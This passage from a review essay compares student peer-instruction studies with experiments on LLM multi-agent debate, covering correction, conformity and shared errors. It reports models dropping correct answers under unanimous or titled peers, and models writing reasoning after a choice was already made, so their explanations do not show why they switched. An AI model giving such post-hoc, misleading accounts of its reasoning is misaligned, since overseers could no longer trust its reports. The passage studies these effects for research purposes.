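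Koriat's evidence comes from questions about perception and general knowledge. Trouche and colleagues report from his earlier work that, on such questions, weighting each person's answer by confidence reproduces the outcome of a group discussion quite well. In Tullis and Goldstone's classes, accuracy rose even on questions that fewer than half the students had got right alone, so Koriat's findings should not be extended to every question that most people get wrong.

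The puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick is stronger evidence, because the wrong answer seemed to be both popular and confidently held. Among people online who got it wrong, the most common confidence rating was the highest available. Only 22% of the Swiss students solved it alone, but 63% ended up in groups that solved it. A group can adopt an unpopular right answer if its supporter can show the others why it is right.

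### Why about a fifth of Singh's split pairs ended wrong

Singh's questions were about physics concepts, where an explanation can help, but 22% of split pairs still lost the right answer. We can't tell from the test scores what happened in any one conversation, but guessing was probably part of it. If each student either knew the answer or picked one of the five options at random, the 56% who were right alone would consist of about 45% who knew the answer and 11% who guessed it, so about a fifth of the right answers would have been guesses. If those lucky guessers lost the right answer in half their discussions, they would account for about 10 of the 22 percentage points. Guessing probably contributed less than that, because students who don't know the answer tend to favor particular wrong options.

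Laughlin and Ellis's conditions suggest explanations for most of the remaining cases. The students had only 50 minutes for 32 questions, which left little more than a minute and a half to read each one and agree on an answer. Some students must also have had the right answer without being able to justify it, a possibility that Tullis and Goldstone raise about their own students. And some partners lacked the ideas they needed to recognise a good explanation. A student who does not know that a changing magnetic field produces a voltage will have trouble following even a clear argument about two coils.

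When students lack a concept that a problem requires, the wrong answer can even sound more convincing. Trouche and colleagues discuss a 1993 study in which Levin and Druyan gave 13-year-olds a problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and angular speed, the rate at which something turns. The children had presumably never learned about angular speed, and discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the children who were wrong may have had more sensible arguments, given what they all knew.

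The student with the right answer is therefore most likely to persuade the other when a short argument from ideas they both already have can settle the question. Persuasion is less likely when the answer is a bare fact, or when the wrong answer rests on a plausible argument that the student who is right cannot refute. Singh's 78% is an average over physics questions, some of which are much easier to argue about than others.

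Some of Singh's pairs may have given up a right answer because they had to agree on one answer sheet, but that is unlikely to be the main reason right answers were lost. Tullis and Goldstone's students each gave their own final answer, so they could keep disagreeing, yet 21% of those who had been right changed to a wrong answer.

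## Both students wrong: how often pairs recover

Unlike a split pair, a pair in which both partners start out wrong has no one to defend the right answer. It ends up right only if someone notices a mistake or the partners work the answer out together. Singh's pairs did this in 29% of such cases. Some had picked the same wrong option and others different ones.

| Wrong answers before discussion | Share of both-wrong cases | Pair then right | Pair kept an original wrong answer | Pair chose a new wrong answer |
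| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 41% | 25% | 67% | 8% |
| Different | 59% | 31% | 55% | 14% |

Two students who agree have little reason to question their answer, so 25% is surprisingly high. Students who disagree know that at least one of them is wrong, which may have helped a little. But the rows cover only about 230 and 340 cases, so the six-point gap could well be due to chance.

### Could they have been guessing?

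Singh argues that pairs that gave up their wrong answers did not choose new ones at random. A pair that drops a shared wrong answer has four options left, three of them wrong, so random choice would produce a new wrong answer three times as often as the right one. Of Singh's pairs that shared a wrong answer, 25% switched to the right one and 8% to a new wrong one. The right answer was therefore chosen about nine times as often as the average new wrong option. Among pairs that started with different wrong answers, it was chosen more than four times as often.

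This is good evidence that the pairs weren't guessing blindly. They may still have eliminated some wrong options and guessed among the rest, which would also beat chance. The result also doesn't show that discussion caused the recoveries.

Singh talked briefly with several students afterwards. They often said they had struggled to interpret the questions alone, and that talking had reminded them of concepts they could not recall by themselves. Students were also more likely to draw field lines, make sketches or write equations in pairs than alone. Singh suggests that pairs may have coped better because a person can hold only a few pieces of information in mind at once, and partners can share the load. These explanations are plausible, but they are about pair work in general, and Singh did not check them against the cases where both students had been wrong.

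### Quantum mechanics

*Peer interaction facilitates co-construction of knowledge in quantum mechanics* (Brundage, Malespina and Singh, 2023) used a similar design with 78 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students. The students took a multiple-choice test of up to 34 questions alone, then retook it during the next class in 36 pairs and two groups of three. Individuals scored 53% and groups 72%.

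When only some members of a group had been right, the group found the right answer 80% of the time on average, close to the 78% in Singh's course, and at least 57% of the time on every question. The rate of co-construction varied much more, from 0% on five questions to 71% on one.

Much of that variation probably comes from the small number of groups per question. The results for the 71% question are consistent with five recoveries among seven groups that started with nobody right. Over the whole test, the rate was roughly 25% when each question is weighted by the number of groups likely to have started that way. If the true rate were 25%, five or more of seven groups would recover about once in 80 tries. Because 32 questions had at least one group that started with nobody right, a rate as high as 71% on one of them could be chance. When Brundage and colleagues pooled the questions by topic,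 the topics with more than one question had rates between 15% and 33%.

Recovery rates were highest on the seven questions that 50–60% of students had answered correctly alone, averaging 41%, compared with 23% on harder questions and 17% on easier ones. On a hard question, two students may lack the necessary knowledge even between them. The figure for easy questions is less reliable because very few groups began with no correct answer.

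Brundage and colleagues also suggest that discussion works better when students' wrong answers are scattered over several options, perhaps because the students are less committed to them. Their own results give this idea only modest support. On the question with the 71% rate, 38% of students had chosen the same wrong option, and hardly anyone had chosen another. On a question with a 38% rate, more than half the students had chosen one wrong option. Over the whole test, though, recovery averaged 33% on the nine questions where no single option attracted half the wrong answers, and 20% on 22 others. (This leaves out one question that had different versions.)

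A popular wrong answer can be close to the right one. The 71% question described a particle whose spin, a quantum property, had a definite value in one direction, and asked which of three statements about later measurements were true. Students who chose the popular wrong option had judged two statements correctly but missed that the third was also true, so a pair could recover by changing its mind about one statement. On another question, 55% of students chose the same wrong option alone and 53% of groups chose it together. Only 10% of the groups in which nobody had answered correctly alone recovered.

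### Graduate students on electricity and magnetism

The 19% co-construction rate among Ghimire and Singh's graduate students is based on few cases. Their 20 groups each answered 32 questions on electricity and magnetism. In just 43 of those 640 cases, nobody in the group started with the right answer, and the group recovered in eight of the 43.

Nearly half of these cases came from three questions, on which only one of 20 groups recovered. On the rest of the test, seven of 23 groups (30%) did. One of the three questions was about an uncharged hollow metal sphere with one charge inside and another outside. The metal shields the inner charge, but nearly half the students answered that the two charges push on each other equally, as Newton's third law might suggest. In ten groups, nobody initially got this question right. One of those groups recovered, and seven settled on the popular wrong answer.

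Having different wrong answers did not help groups on the question about two coils, which Singh's introductory students had also found difficult. In five groups, nobody had the right answer at the start, and in four of those the members disagreed. All five groups ended with a wrong answer that a member had brought to the discussion.

Six of the eight recoveries on the whole test came from groups whose members had disagreed. In Singh's course, 59% of pairs in which both students were wrong had different answers. If the share was similar here, about five of the eight recoveries would have come from such groups even if disagreement made no difference, so the six recoveries are little evidence that disagreement helps.

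Results were very different on a test that covered only magnetism. Ghimire and Singh (2025), in *Using Unguided Peer Collaboration to Facilitate Early Educators' Pedagogical Development*, gave it to 43 first-year graduate students, who scored 74% individually and 94% in 19 groups. When no one in a group had answered a question correctly alone, the group got it right 72% of the time.

That figure probably rests on a few dozen cases. On nine of the 30 questions, every group had at least one member who was right. On 17 of the other 21, the recovery rate was either 0% or 100%, as one would expect when only one or two groups had no member who was right. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why 72% is so far above 19%. Both studies tested first-year graduate students in a course on teaching, so the difference probably comes more from the questions than from the students.

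One magnetism question asked for the force on one of two parallel wires in an external magnetic field. The force depends on both the external field and the field of the other wire. Working alone, 21% of students chose the direction they would get from the external field only, and 7% chose the opposite direction, which they would get from the other wire only. A student who had considered one force could therefore be grouped with a student who had considered the other, and between them they would have both. Every group answered this question correctly.

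### When neighbours agree on a wrong answer

Tullis and Goldstone report that students whose partner agreed with them changed their answers less than 3% of the time. Most of those students agreed on the right answer and had no reason to change it, so the low rate doesn't necessarily contradict Singh.

The figures for wrong answers allow a fairer comparison. Overall, 28% of wrong answers became right. A wrong student's partner disagreed 57% of the time, and 42% of those students then switched to the right answer. The partner gave the same wrong answer the other 43% of the time. If x is the share of students in that last group who switched to the right answer, then

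$$0.57\times0.42+0.43\,x=0.28$$

so x is about 9%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 12%.

| Study | Form of the final answer | Both-wrong cases that ended right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singh, all pairs | Joint | 29% |
| Singh, same wrong answer | Joint | 25% |
| Brundage and colleagues | Joint | about 25% |
| Ghimire and Singh, electricity and magnetism | Joint | 19% |
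| Ghimire and Singh, magnetism only | Joint | 72% |
| Tullis and Goldstone, same wrong answer | Individual | about 9% |

Students who shared a wrong answer recovered well over twice as often in Singh's course as in Tullis and Goldstone's classes. The courses covered different subjects, and Singh's students had more at stake, with an exam coming up. The procedure probably mattered too.

Singh's pairs could spend more time on the hard questions, though their discussions were not unusually long. They had already worked through the whole test alone, and they then started again with a blank answer sheet and had to agree on what to write. Tullis and Goldstone's students had only just voted when they turned to their neighbours. Finding that a neighbour had voted the same way may have seemed like a good reason to stop thinking about the question.

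Some answers would also have changed without any discussion. Singh's control students, who took the test alone twice, achieved 14% of the possible improvement on their second attempt, so at least 14% of their wrong answers must have become right. If each partner in a both-wrong pair had an independent 14% chance of finding the right answer on a second attempt, at least one would find it in 26% of pairs. Suppose that when only one partner found it, that student persuaded the other 78% of the time, as in the split pairs. About 21% of both-wrong pairs would then end up right, even if discussion never produced a new idea.

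That would account for most of Singh's 29%, but the estimate is rough. It may be too high because the control students had two more weeks of teaching before their second attempt, and because two students who both miss a hard question are likely to miss it again. It may also be too low, because the 14% is a net figure and some right answers presumably became wrong. Brundage and colleagues' students also had time between classes to think again. None of these studies asked students to answer again alone just before the discussion, so co-construction rates probably include quite a few mistakes that one partner would have corrected without it.

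### A follow-up question answered alone

Smith's genetics course used follow-up questions 16 times during the term. Students answered them alone, before being told the right answer to the question they had just discussed.

In *Do Students Really Learn from Peer Discussion in Computing?*, Porter, Bailey Lee and colleagues (2011) repeated the experiment in a computer architecture course with 51 students and a theory of computation course with 45. They tossed a coin to order each pair of questions, so that the easier one would not always come second. The first row below gives a share of all students, and each later row a share of the students it describes.

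| | Genetics | Architecture | Theory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on the first question alone | 52% | 50% | 49% |
| Of those wrong alone, right after discussion | 42% | 59% | 48% |
| Of those who went from wrong to right, right on the follow-up | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| Of those wrong both times, right on the follow-up | 44% | 40% | 28% |
| Of those right both times, right on the follow-up | 90% | 76% | 62% |

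Students who had switched to the right answer did much better on the follow-up than students who had stayed wrong. If the switchers had only copied a neighbour, the two groups should have done about equally well, unless the copiers were better students to begin with. Porter and colleagues found that the switchers' success rate was between 85% and 89% of the rate for students who had been right both times in all three courses.

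Many students who were still wrong after the discussion answered the follow-up question correctly, including 44% of those in genetics. They may have learned something from a discussion that reached the wrong conclusion. But some may have found the follow-up easier or guessed correctly, and no comparison group answered both questions without discussion.

These figures follow individual students, so they do not show directly what happened in groups where nobody was right. We can estimate this by working out how many students could have got the answer from a neighbour. On the hard architecture questions, 24% of students were right alone, and 40% of the others became right after discussion. If students had talked in random pairs, only 24% of the wrong ones would have had a right partner. Even if every right partner had convinced the other student, another 16% of the wrong students would have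 had to recover in pairs where both were wrong. That is about 21% of the students in those pairs.

The result depends heavily on group size. In random groups of three, 42% of the wrong students would have had at least one partner who was right, which is enough to explain the whole change. But right students don't always persuade their partners, so some groups with nobody right probably recovered too, though the number is very uncertain.

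The same calculation cannot show any recovery in the genetics course as a whole, because only 42% of the wrong students became right, while 52% would have had a right partner even in random pairs. The follow-up question gives better evidence. The genetics students scored higher on it than they had after discussing the first question, especially when the questions were hard. If they had only been copying, their scores should have fallen. In the computing courses, scores usually fell but stayed above the level before discussion.

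Students disagreed about whether someone in the group had to know the answer for a discussion to be productive. In genetics, 47% said this was not necessary, compared with 31% in architecture and 22% in theory. One computing student wrote, "If nobody knows the answer, you get nowhere." Another thought that each person might know a different part of the answer.

### Counterintuitive questions

Recovery is hardest to find when nearly everyone has the same wrong intuition. In *Peer instruction's Achilles' heel*, Ospanbekov, Maxutov and colleagues (2024) gave 40 future physics teachers in Kazakhstan 30 questions about forces and motion whose obvious answers were wrong. The students answered each question alone, discussed it for two or three minutes and answered again.

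Ospanbekov and colleagues' totals rose slightly after discussion, from 291 right answers out of 1,200 to 297, although they write that discussion lowered accuracy. They report that 26% of right answers became wrong and 9% of wrong answers became right. Since there were initially about three times as many wrong answers as right ones, these rates amount to about 76 losses and 82 gains.

The 9% is low even though it includes students whose partner was right. On 11 of the questions, no student was right before or after discussion. If they talked in pairs, about 220 conversations between two wrong students produced no recoveries. Random guessing should have produced a few right answers, so the wrong options must have been extremely attractive, unless there was a problem with the scoring. The students' average confidence over all 30 questions rose from 6.4 to 8.2 out of 10.

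### What recovery depends on

In every study here except the one on magnetism, most pairs that started out wrong stayed wrong. When students had to agree on a joint answer, between a fifth and a third of these pairs typically recovered, though one partner might have found some of those answers alone. When students had just voted for the same wrong answer, the figure was closer to a tenth.

Recovery seems most likely when the partners together already know enough to reach the answer, as with the two forces on the wire, or when they once knew the material and need only a reminder. Both conditions seem more likely among graduate students returning to introductory magnetism than among people meeting a concept for the first time.

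It also helps if both students can find out that they are wrong. Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000), in *Two Wrongs May Make a Right ... If They Argue Together!*, studied students who misunderstood decimals. Partners who followed different wrong rules could reach the right one when they argued and could test their ideas, for example with a calculator. Singh's pairs had no such test, so when they disagreed, they could tell that at least one answer was wrong, but not that both were. More than half of these pairs settled on an answer that one partner already had.

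Students who share a misconception have even less to help them correct it, because each partner's answer seems to confirm the other's. In Tullis and Goldstone's classes, the confidence of students who had agreed on a wrong answer rose by about one point on a ten-point scale after discussion.

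## One model right and others wrong: correction against corruption

Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* gives an example in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answers a multiple-choice question about why an ice cube melts in someone's hand. The model correctly answers that heat flows from the hand into the ice. The next prompt tells it that three peers all chose the opposite, and it switches to their answer. Hu made up the peers, who offered no reasons, so the model gave up a correct answer without seeing any argument against it.

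In a full debate, the model also reads the other members' reasoning before it keeps or changes its answer. It can keep a correct answer because it finds a mistake in the other responses, or because it favours what it wrote before. If it switches to a wrong answer, the cause may be a persuasive argument or the number of members who disagreed, but it might also have switched without seeing their responses.

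### Changes that need no peer

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when nobody disagrees with it. Five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions, and the researchers followed up 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Of the 5,200 first answers to those questions, 37% were right. Each copy then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from its first answer. In one run it only reconsidered that answer, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

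Copies that only reconsidered their own answers changed 37% of them. The rate rose to 47% when they saw the others' answers and to 51% when they also saw the reasoning. The average copy's accuracy rose from 36.9% to 42.2% after reconsidering alone and to 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning, so reconsidering alone accounted for more than half of the gain.

These rates apply to questions on which copies of the model already disagreed, the ones the model is least sure about. The rates also differ widely between models. On the same kind of question, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The wording of the request also affects the rate. On a harder set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider.

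To isolate the influence of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 answers that the copies had kept after reconsidering them. When the copies saw the others' answers, they replaced 960 of these (29%) with an answer that a peer had given. This figure probably overstates the peers' influence, because a copy that kept its answer after reconsidering once might have changed it after reconsidering again. The peers were also copies of the same model, so a copy that changed its answer would often have chosen one of theirs without seeing it. The ten-point rise in the overall rate of change is a more cautious estimate.

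### Does the right answer have an advantage?

Of those 960 changes, 349 were corrections, 295 were corruptions, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The copies had more wrong answers to correct than right ones to lose, so the rates are more informative than the counts. They lost 20% of the right answers they had kept after reconsideration and corrected 19% of the wrong ones. But about half the copies with a wrong answer had no peer with the right one. Of the copies that did have such a peer, 38% adopted the right answer.

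Comparing 38% with 20% is still not quite fair, because the two groups differed in how many peers shared the copy's first answer. After adjusting for this, Hao and colleagues put the correction rate at 33% and the corruption rate at 24%, a gap of about nine percentage points. The gap in Tullis and Goldstone's classes was more than twice as large, though pairs of students and groups of five models are not directly comparable.

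Reading the others' reasoning made the copies more willing to change their answers but no better at choosing when to do so. It raised the adjusted correction rate to 40%, but it also raised the corruption rate to 32%. A majority vote on all 4,900 questions scored 77.35% whether the copies had read each other's reasoning or had only reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong.

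Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) were more pessimistic in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. They gave four small open models 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six simulated peers, again without reasons. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In others, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The table shows how often the models changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. The last column shows how often they changed their answer at all when all six peers said they were unsure.

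| Model | Right to wrong: mixed peers | Right to wrong: all peers wrong | Wrong to right: mixed peers | Wrong to right: all peers right | Any change: peers unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 96% | 56% | 98% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18% | 80% | 44% | 59% | 44% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 61% | 24% | 40% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 18% | 3% | 5% | 9% |
| All four | 16% | 63% | 33% | 52% | 25% |

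When peers were unanimously wrong, 63% of a model's right answers became wrong. When they were unanimously right, 52% of its wrong answers became right. Part of that 11-point gap must come from the questions, since the ones a model gets wrong at first tend to be harder. Qu and colleagues report a larger difference because they measure from the mixed condition, where unanimous wrong peers raised the corruption rate by 47 points and unanimous right peers raised the correction rate by only 19. This exaggerates the difference, because the right answer was already the most popular one in the mixed condition, which left less room for further corrections and more room for corruption.

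A better test uses only the questions that a model initially got wrong. On these questions, the models adopted the right answer 52% of the time when all six peers agreed on it, and switched to a randomly chosen wrong answer 57% of the time when all six agreed on that. So when peers gave no reasons, the models were no more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. This fits Claidière and colleagues' finding that people also need to hear the reasons.

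The four models differed far more in how readily they adopted their peers' answers than in which answers they adopted. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed a unanimous group, whether the group was right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B rarely did. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B changed 44% of their answers even when all six peers were unsure, so some of their changes from right to wrong answers were probably due to instability rather than peer influence.

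### Plausible wrong arguments

In the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, no student gave up a right answer after reading a wrong argument. Models are easier to mislead, at least on questions where they are vulnerable. Hao and colleagues selected 500 cases from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed to give up a right answer after reading its peers' reasoning. They told the model that it had previously given the right answer, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The peer gave the answer alone, insisted that it was correct, added general text that did not address the problem, or argued plausibly for it.

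| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| Insistence that it was correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| General text | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The figures show how often each model adopted the wrong answer. They would be much lower on ordinary questions, and comparing the models is unfair to GPT-4o because Hao and colleagues chose the questions to target its weaknesses. Within each column, though, a plausible argument led the model to adopt the wrong answer most often. General text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely, so only some models seem to mistake text that looks like reasoning for a real argument.

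The difference from the students probably has a lot to do with the problems. The bat-and-ball puzzle is easy to check, but many exam questions depend on knowledge a model may not have. A model that does not know the relevant fact has no good way to reject a fluent argument that gets it wrong.

### Outnumbered

A model in a group of three or more often faces a majority, which can't happen in a pair. In another experiment with GPT-4o, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of a model's four peers had the right answer. The model ended up right 6% of the time when no peers were right, 14% when one was, 61% when two were, and 89% when three were. The first correct peer therefore added only about eight percentage points, while the second added another 47.

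Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that models starting with the right answer were most likely to abandon it when no other model in the group agreed, and less likely to do so the more models agreed.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, had three copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge whether a solution to a problem was correct, given a reference answer. The copies gave verdicts separately, then criticised each other's verdicts and revised their own for up to five rounds, stopping once they agreed. When the copies disagreed at the start, a correct copy gave in to wrong arguments in 35–40% of cases.

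The debate scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy judging alone. The loss was small despite the high rate of giving in, partly because the copies usually agreed from the start. Another reason is that when a correct copy gives in to the other two, the group's verdict doesn't change. With only two possible verdicts, three copies that disagree must split two to one, so if the lone copy is correct, the majority is already wrong. Giving in does, however, remove the disagreement, which was the only sign that the verdict might be wrong.

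### When debate loses more than it gains

Wynn and colleagues ran debates in groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The groups debated everyday-knowledge questions, exam questions and grade-school word problems, with five samples of 100 questions of each type. GPT-4o-mini was the strongest model and Mistral-7B by far the weakest. For six of the ten groups, the table compares a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

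| Group | Everyday knowledge | Exam questions | Word problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
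| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |

Many of these changes are within the margin of error, but accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, including all ten groups on everyday knowledge. On average, accuracy fell by about 3.4 points on both everyday knowledge and exam questions, and rose slightly on word problems.

Individual models also changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A group that is mostly right has more right answers to lose, so this could happen even if wrong arguments were no more persuasive than right ones. If 80 of 100 answers are right, and a tenth of the right answers become wrong and a tenth of the wrong ones become right, the group loses eight right answers and gains two. Wynn and colleagues also had no reflection control, so some of the losses may have come from the kind of instability that Hao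 and colleagues measured.

One possible explanation was that the models favoured agreeing with each other over answering correctly. To test this, Wynn and colleagues told each model it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. Corruptions did not become significantly rarer, and in many cases they became more common.

Hu's argument helps explain why. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so a model can avoid harmful changes only as well as it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Hu measured this ability as the chance that a signal, such as the model's confidence, would rank a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The best signals for six model families scored between 0.64 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A promised reward may increase a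 model's effort, but it gives the model no information about which answer is right.

### Decided before the reasoning starts

When a model changes its answer during a debate, it usually explains why. Batra and colleagues tested whether the explanation led to the change, using MAD Bench, a set of 2,400 questions divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral values, and safety. Only 1,700 of the questions have a reference answer, so on the other 700 the researchers could record a changed answer but not score it as right or wrong. They used groups of three copies of the same model and repeated the test with three small open models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters.

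The researchers took responses in which a copy had changed its answer, cut them off at various points and made the copy choose an option immediately. At the earliest point, the copy had read the new prompt but had not yet written any reasoning. The table shows how often its forced choice matched the new answer it had given in the full response.

| Model | After reading its peers | After reconsidering alone |
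| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 49% | 13% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the copy had written any reasoning. Some of the difference between the columns is expected because the peers' messages offer an alternative, while a copy reconsidering alone has to come up with its own. Still, in many debates the copy seems to have made its choice first and then written an explanation to justify it.

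Copies that kept their answers chose the same answer in the forced test 97–99% of the time, so few of them first leaned towards their peers' answer and then returned to their own after reasoning. But what a model writes can still affect its answer. When Batra and colleagues inserted reasoning that Qwen3.5-9B had written for a different question, the gap between debate and reflection shrank from 43 points to less than five. Meaningless filler of the same length left the gap almost unchanged.

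The explanations models write for their changes are also a poor guide to whether those changes helped. Hu trained a classifier to tell harmful changes from helpful ones using only these explanations, and it did no better than chance.

### What moves the reader

Although a model may decide before writing any reasoning of its own, its peers' reasoning affects that decision. Batra and colleagues measured the effect of a message by how far it moved the model from its own answer X towards a peer's answer Y:

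$$m=\ln p(Y)-\ln p(X)$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to each answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, showing only the peers' final answers raised m by 0.59, which multiplied the odds of Y against X by about 1.8. Showing the reasoning without the final-answer line raised m by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by about 3.7. The share due to reasoning is 1.31 ÷ (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. For Gemma-4-E4B, the share was 60%.

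The true share may be lower, because a worked solution usually reveals its answer even without the last line. A large share also doesn't mean that the models recognised sound reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share was 66% for knowledge questions and 70% for questions about values, many of which have no correct answer.

The same message also had a different effect depending on who had supposedly written it. In one experiment, Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a copy saw a peer's response as its own and its own as a peer's. In another, they described a peer as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplied the odds in favour of the message.

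| Change of label | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reader's own response instead of a peer's | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

A model that prefers its own response is less likely to change it, whether it is right or wrong. Moving a response to another place in the prompt made almost no difference, so the preference depended on the response's label rather than its position. Tullis and Goldstone's students showed a similar preference for their own answers.

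It is sensible to give more weight to a good track record than to a title, and a peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than one with no description. But the models knew a peer's record only from its label, so a false claim of reliability would presumably have influenced them just as much.

Qu and colleagues also tested titles, such as "team leader". Giving one of the mixed peers a title raised the corruption rate from 16% to 21% and lowered the correction rate from 33% to 30%. They also report that models followed titled peers about 30 percentage points more often as the number with titles rose from one to five, whether those peers were right or wrong. However, all the titled peers gave one answer and all the others gave another, so each new title also added a vote for the titled peers' answer. The increase may therefore be due more to majority size than to authority.

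Batra and colleagues tested three small models, and larger ones may behave differently. The sizes of these effects vary a good deal even among the three. A professor's title more than doubled the odds for Gemma-4-E4B but had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

### When a lone correct model prevails

The clearest cases of models overturning a wrong majority come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* used puzzles in which each character is a knight (who always tells the truth), a knave (who always lies) or a spy (who may do either). The models had to work out each character's role. They discussed one character at a time and could revise their answer for that character after each discussion.

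Such a puzzle often allows a short argument that another model can check. Suppose a character says, "I am a knave." A knight can't say this because it would be false, and a knave can't because it would be true. The character must therefore be a spy, and a model that sees this can prove it to the others. Laughlin and Ellis thought a lone correct member of a group needed this kind of demonstration.

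The listener must also be able to follow the argument, which may be why the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite so rarely left a wrong majority. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so 30% of the time, almost as often as gemini-2.5-flash. Such reversals were rare, but they contributed more to final accuracy than any other kind of change. Models were also more likely to keep a right answer against a majority than to give up a wrong one, which could come from good judgement, attachment to their own answers or both.

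The share of puzzles that the groups solved completely rose from 17% to 69% for four characters and from 3% to 36% for eight. These are some of the largest gains in the literature, but they cannot all be attributed to persuasion. The models' first answers covered every character at once, while the debate let them work through the characters one by one. A stronger model could also break ties at the end, and there was no control in which models reflected on their answers without debating.

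A stronger model probably also corrected weaker ones on Wynn and colleagues' word problems. A vote between one GPT-4o-mini and two copies of Llama-3.1-8B scored 88.4% before debate and 92.8% after it, almost as high as the 93.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone. The two Llama copies had probably often been wrong together and then accepted GPT-4o-mini's solution. When two copies of Mistral-7B replaced them, debate lowered the score from 90.2% to 87.8%. Mistral-7B solved only 34% of the problems alone, so it may have been too weak to recognise a correct solution.

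On questions about everyday knowledge, the group with two Llama copies lost 1.8 points. A model can check a calculation line by line, but it can't check a fact it doesn't know that way. Hu's results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, fit this explanation. On the hard questions, a correct minority lost to the majority between 71% and 100% of the time, though each figure is based on only about 5 to 21 cases.

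## All models wrong: shared errors before discussion begins

Student groups that had to agree on a joint answer typically got it right in a fifth to a third of the cases where every member started out wrong. Researchers have measured fairly well how often AI models are wrong together, but they have hardly measured how often the models then reach the right answer.

### Why models make the same mistakes

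Copies of one model store the same knowledge, so they all have the same gaps. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the different models, where 0 means no overlap beyond chance and 1 means the answers are always wrong on the same questions. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three from the best model.

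A correlation of 0.42 is still high for systems that mostly come from different companies. The companies probably train on much of the same public text, so a common mistake in that text can end up in all their models. They also use similar methods to turn a raw model into an assistant, and some train their models on other models' output.

There is little direct evidence on which of these causes matters most. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, so this training may be partly responsible. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that changing a model's architecture, its basic network design, may not be enough to make models differ.

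Models can also share an error that comes from their input rather than their training. If a search tool gives three models the same false page, all three may reason sensibly from it to the same wrong answer.

### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Two accurate models will often be right on the same questions just by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. Error consistency, a common measure of overlap, corrects for this:

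$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If the two models matched on 91% of questions, k would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

This measure does not depend on which wrong answers the models give. Two models that missed exactly the same questions would score 1 even if they chose different wrong options every time. In a discussion, their disagreement could still show that at least one of them was wrong.

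Goel and colleagues therefore count matching answers instead of matching success. Their measure, CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. For each question, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products:

$$c_{\text{obs}}=\text{average over questions of}\ \sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

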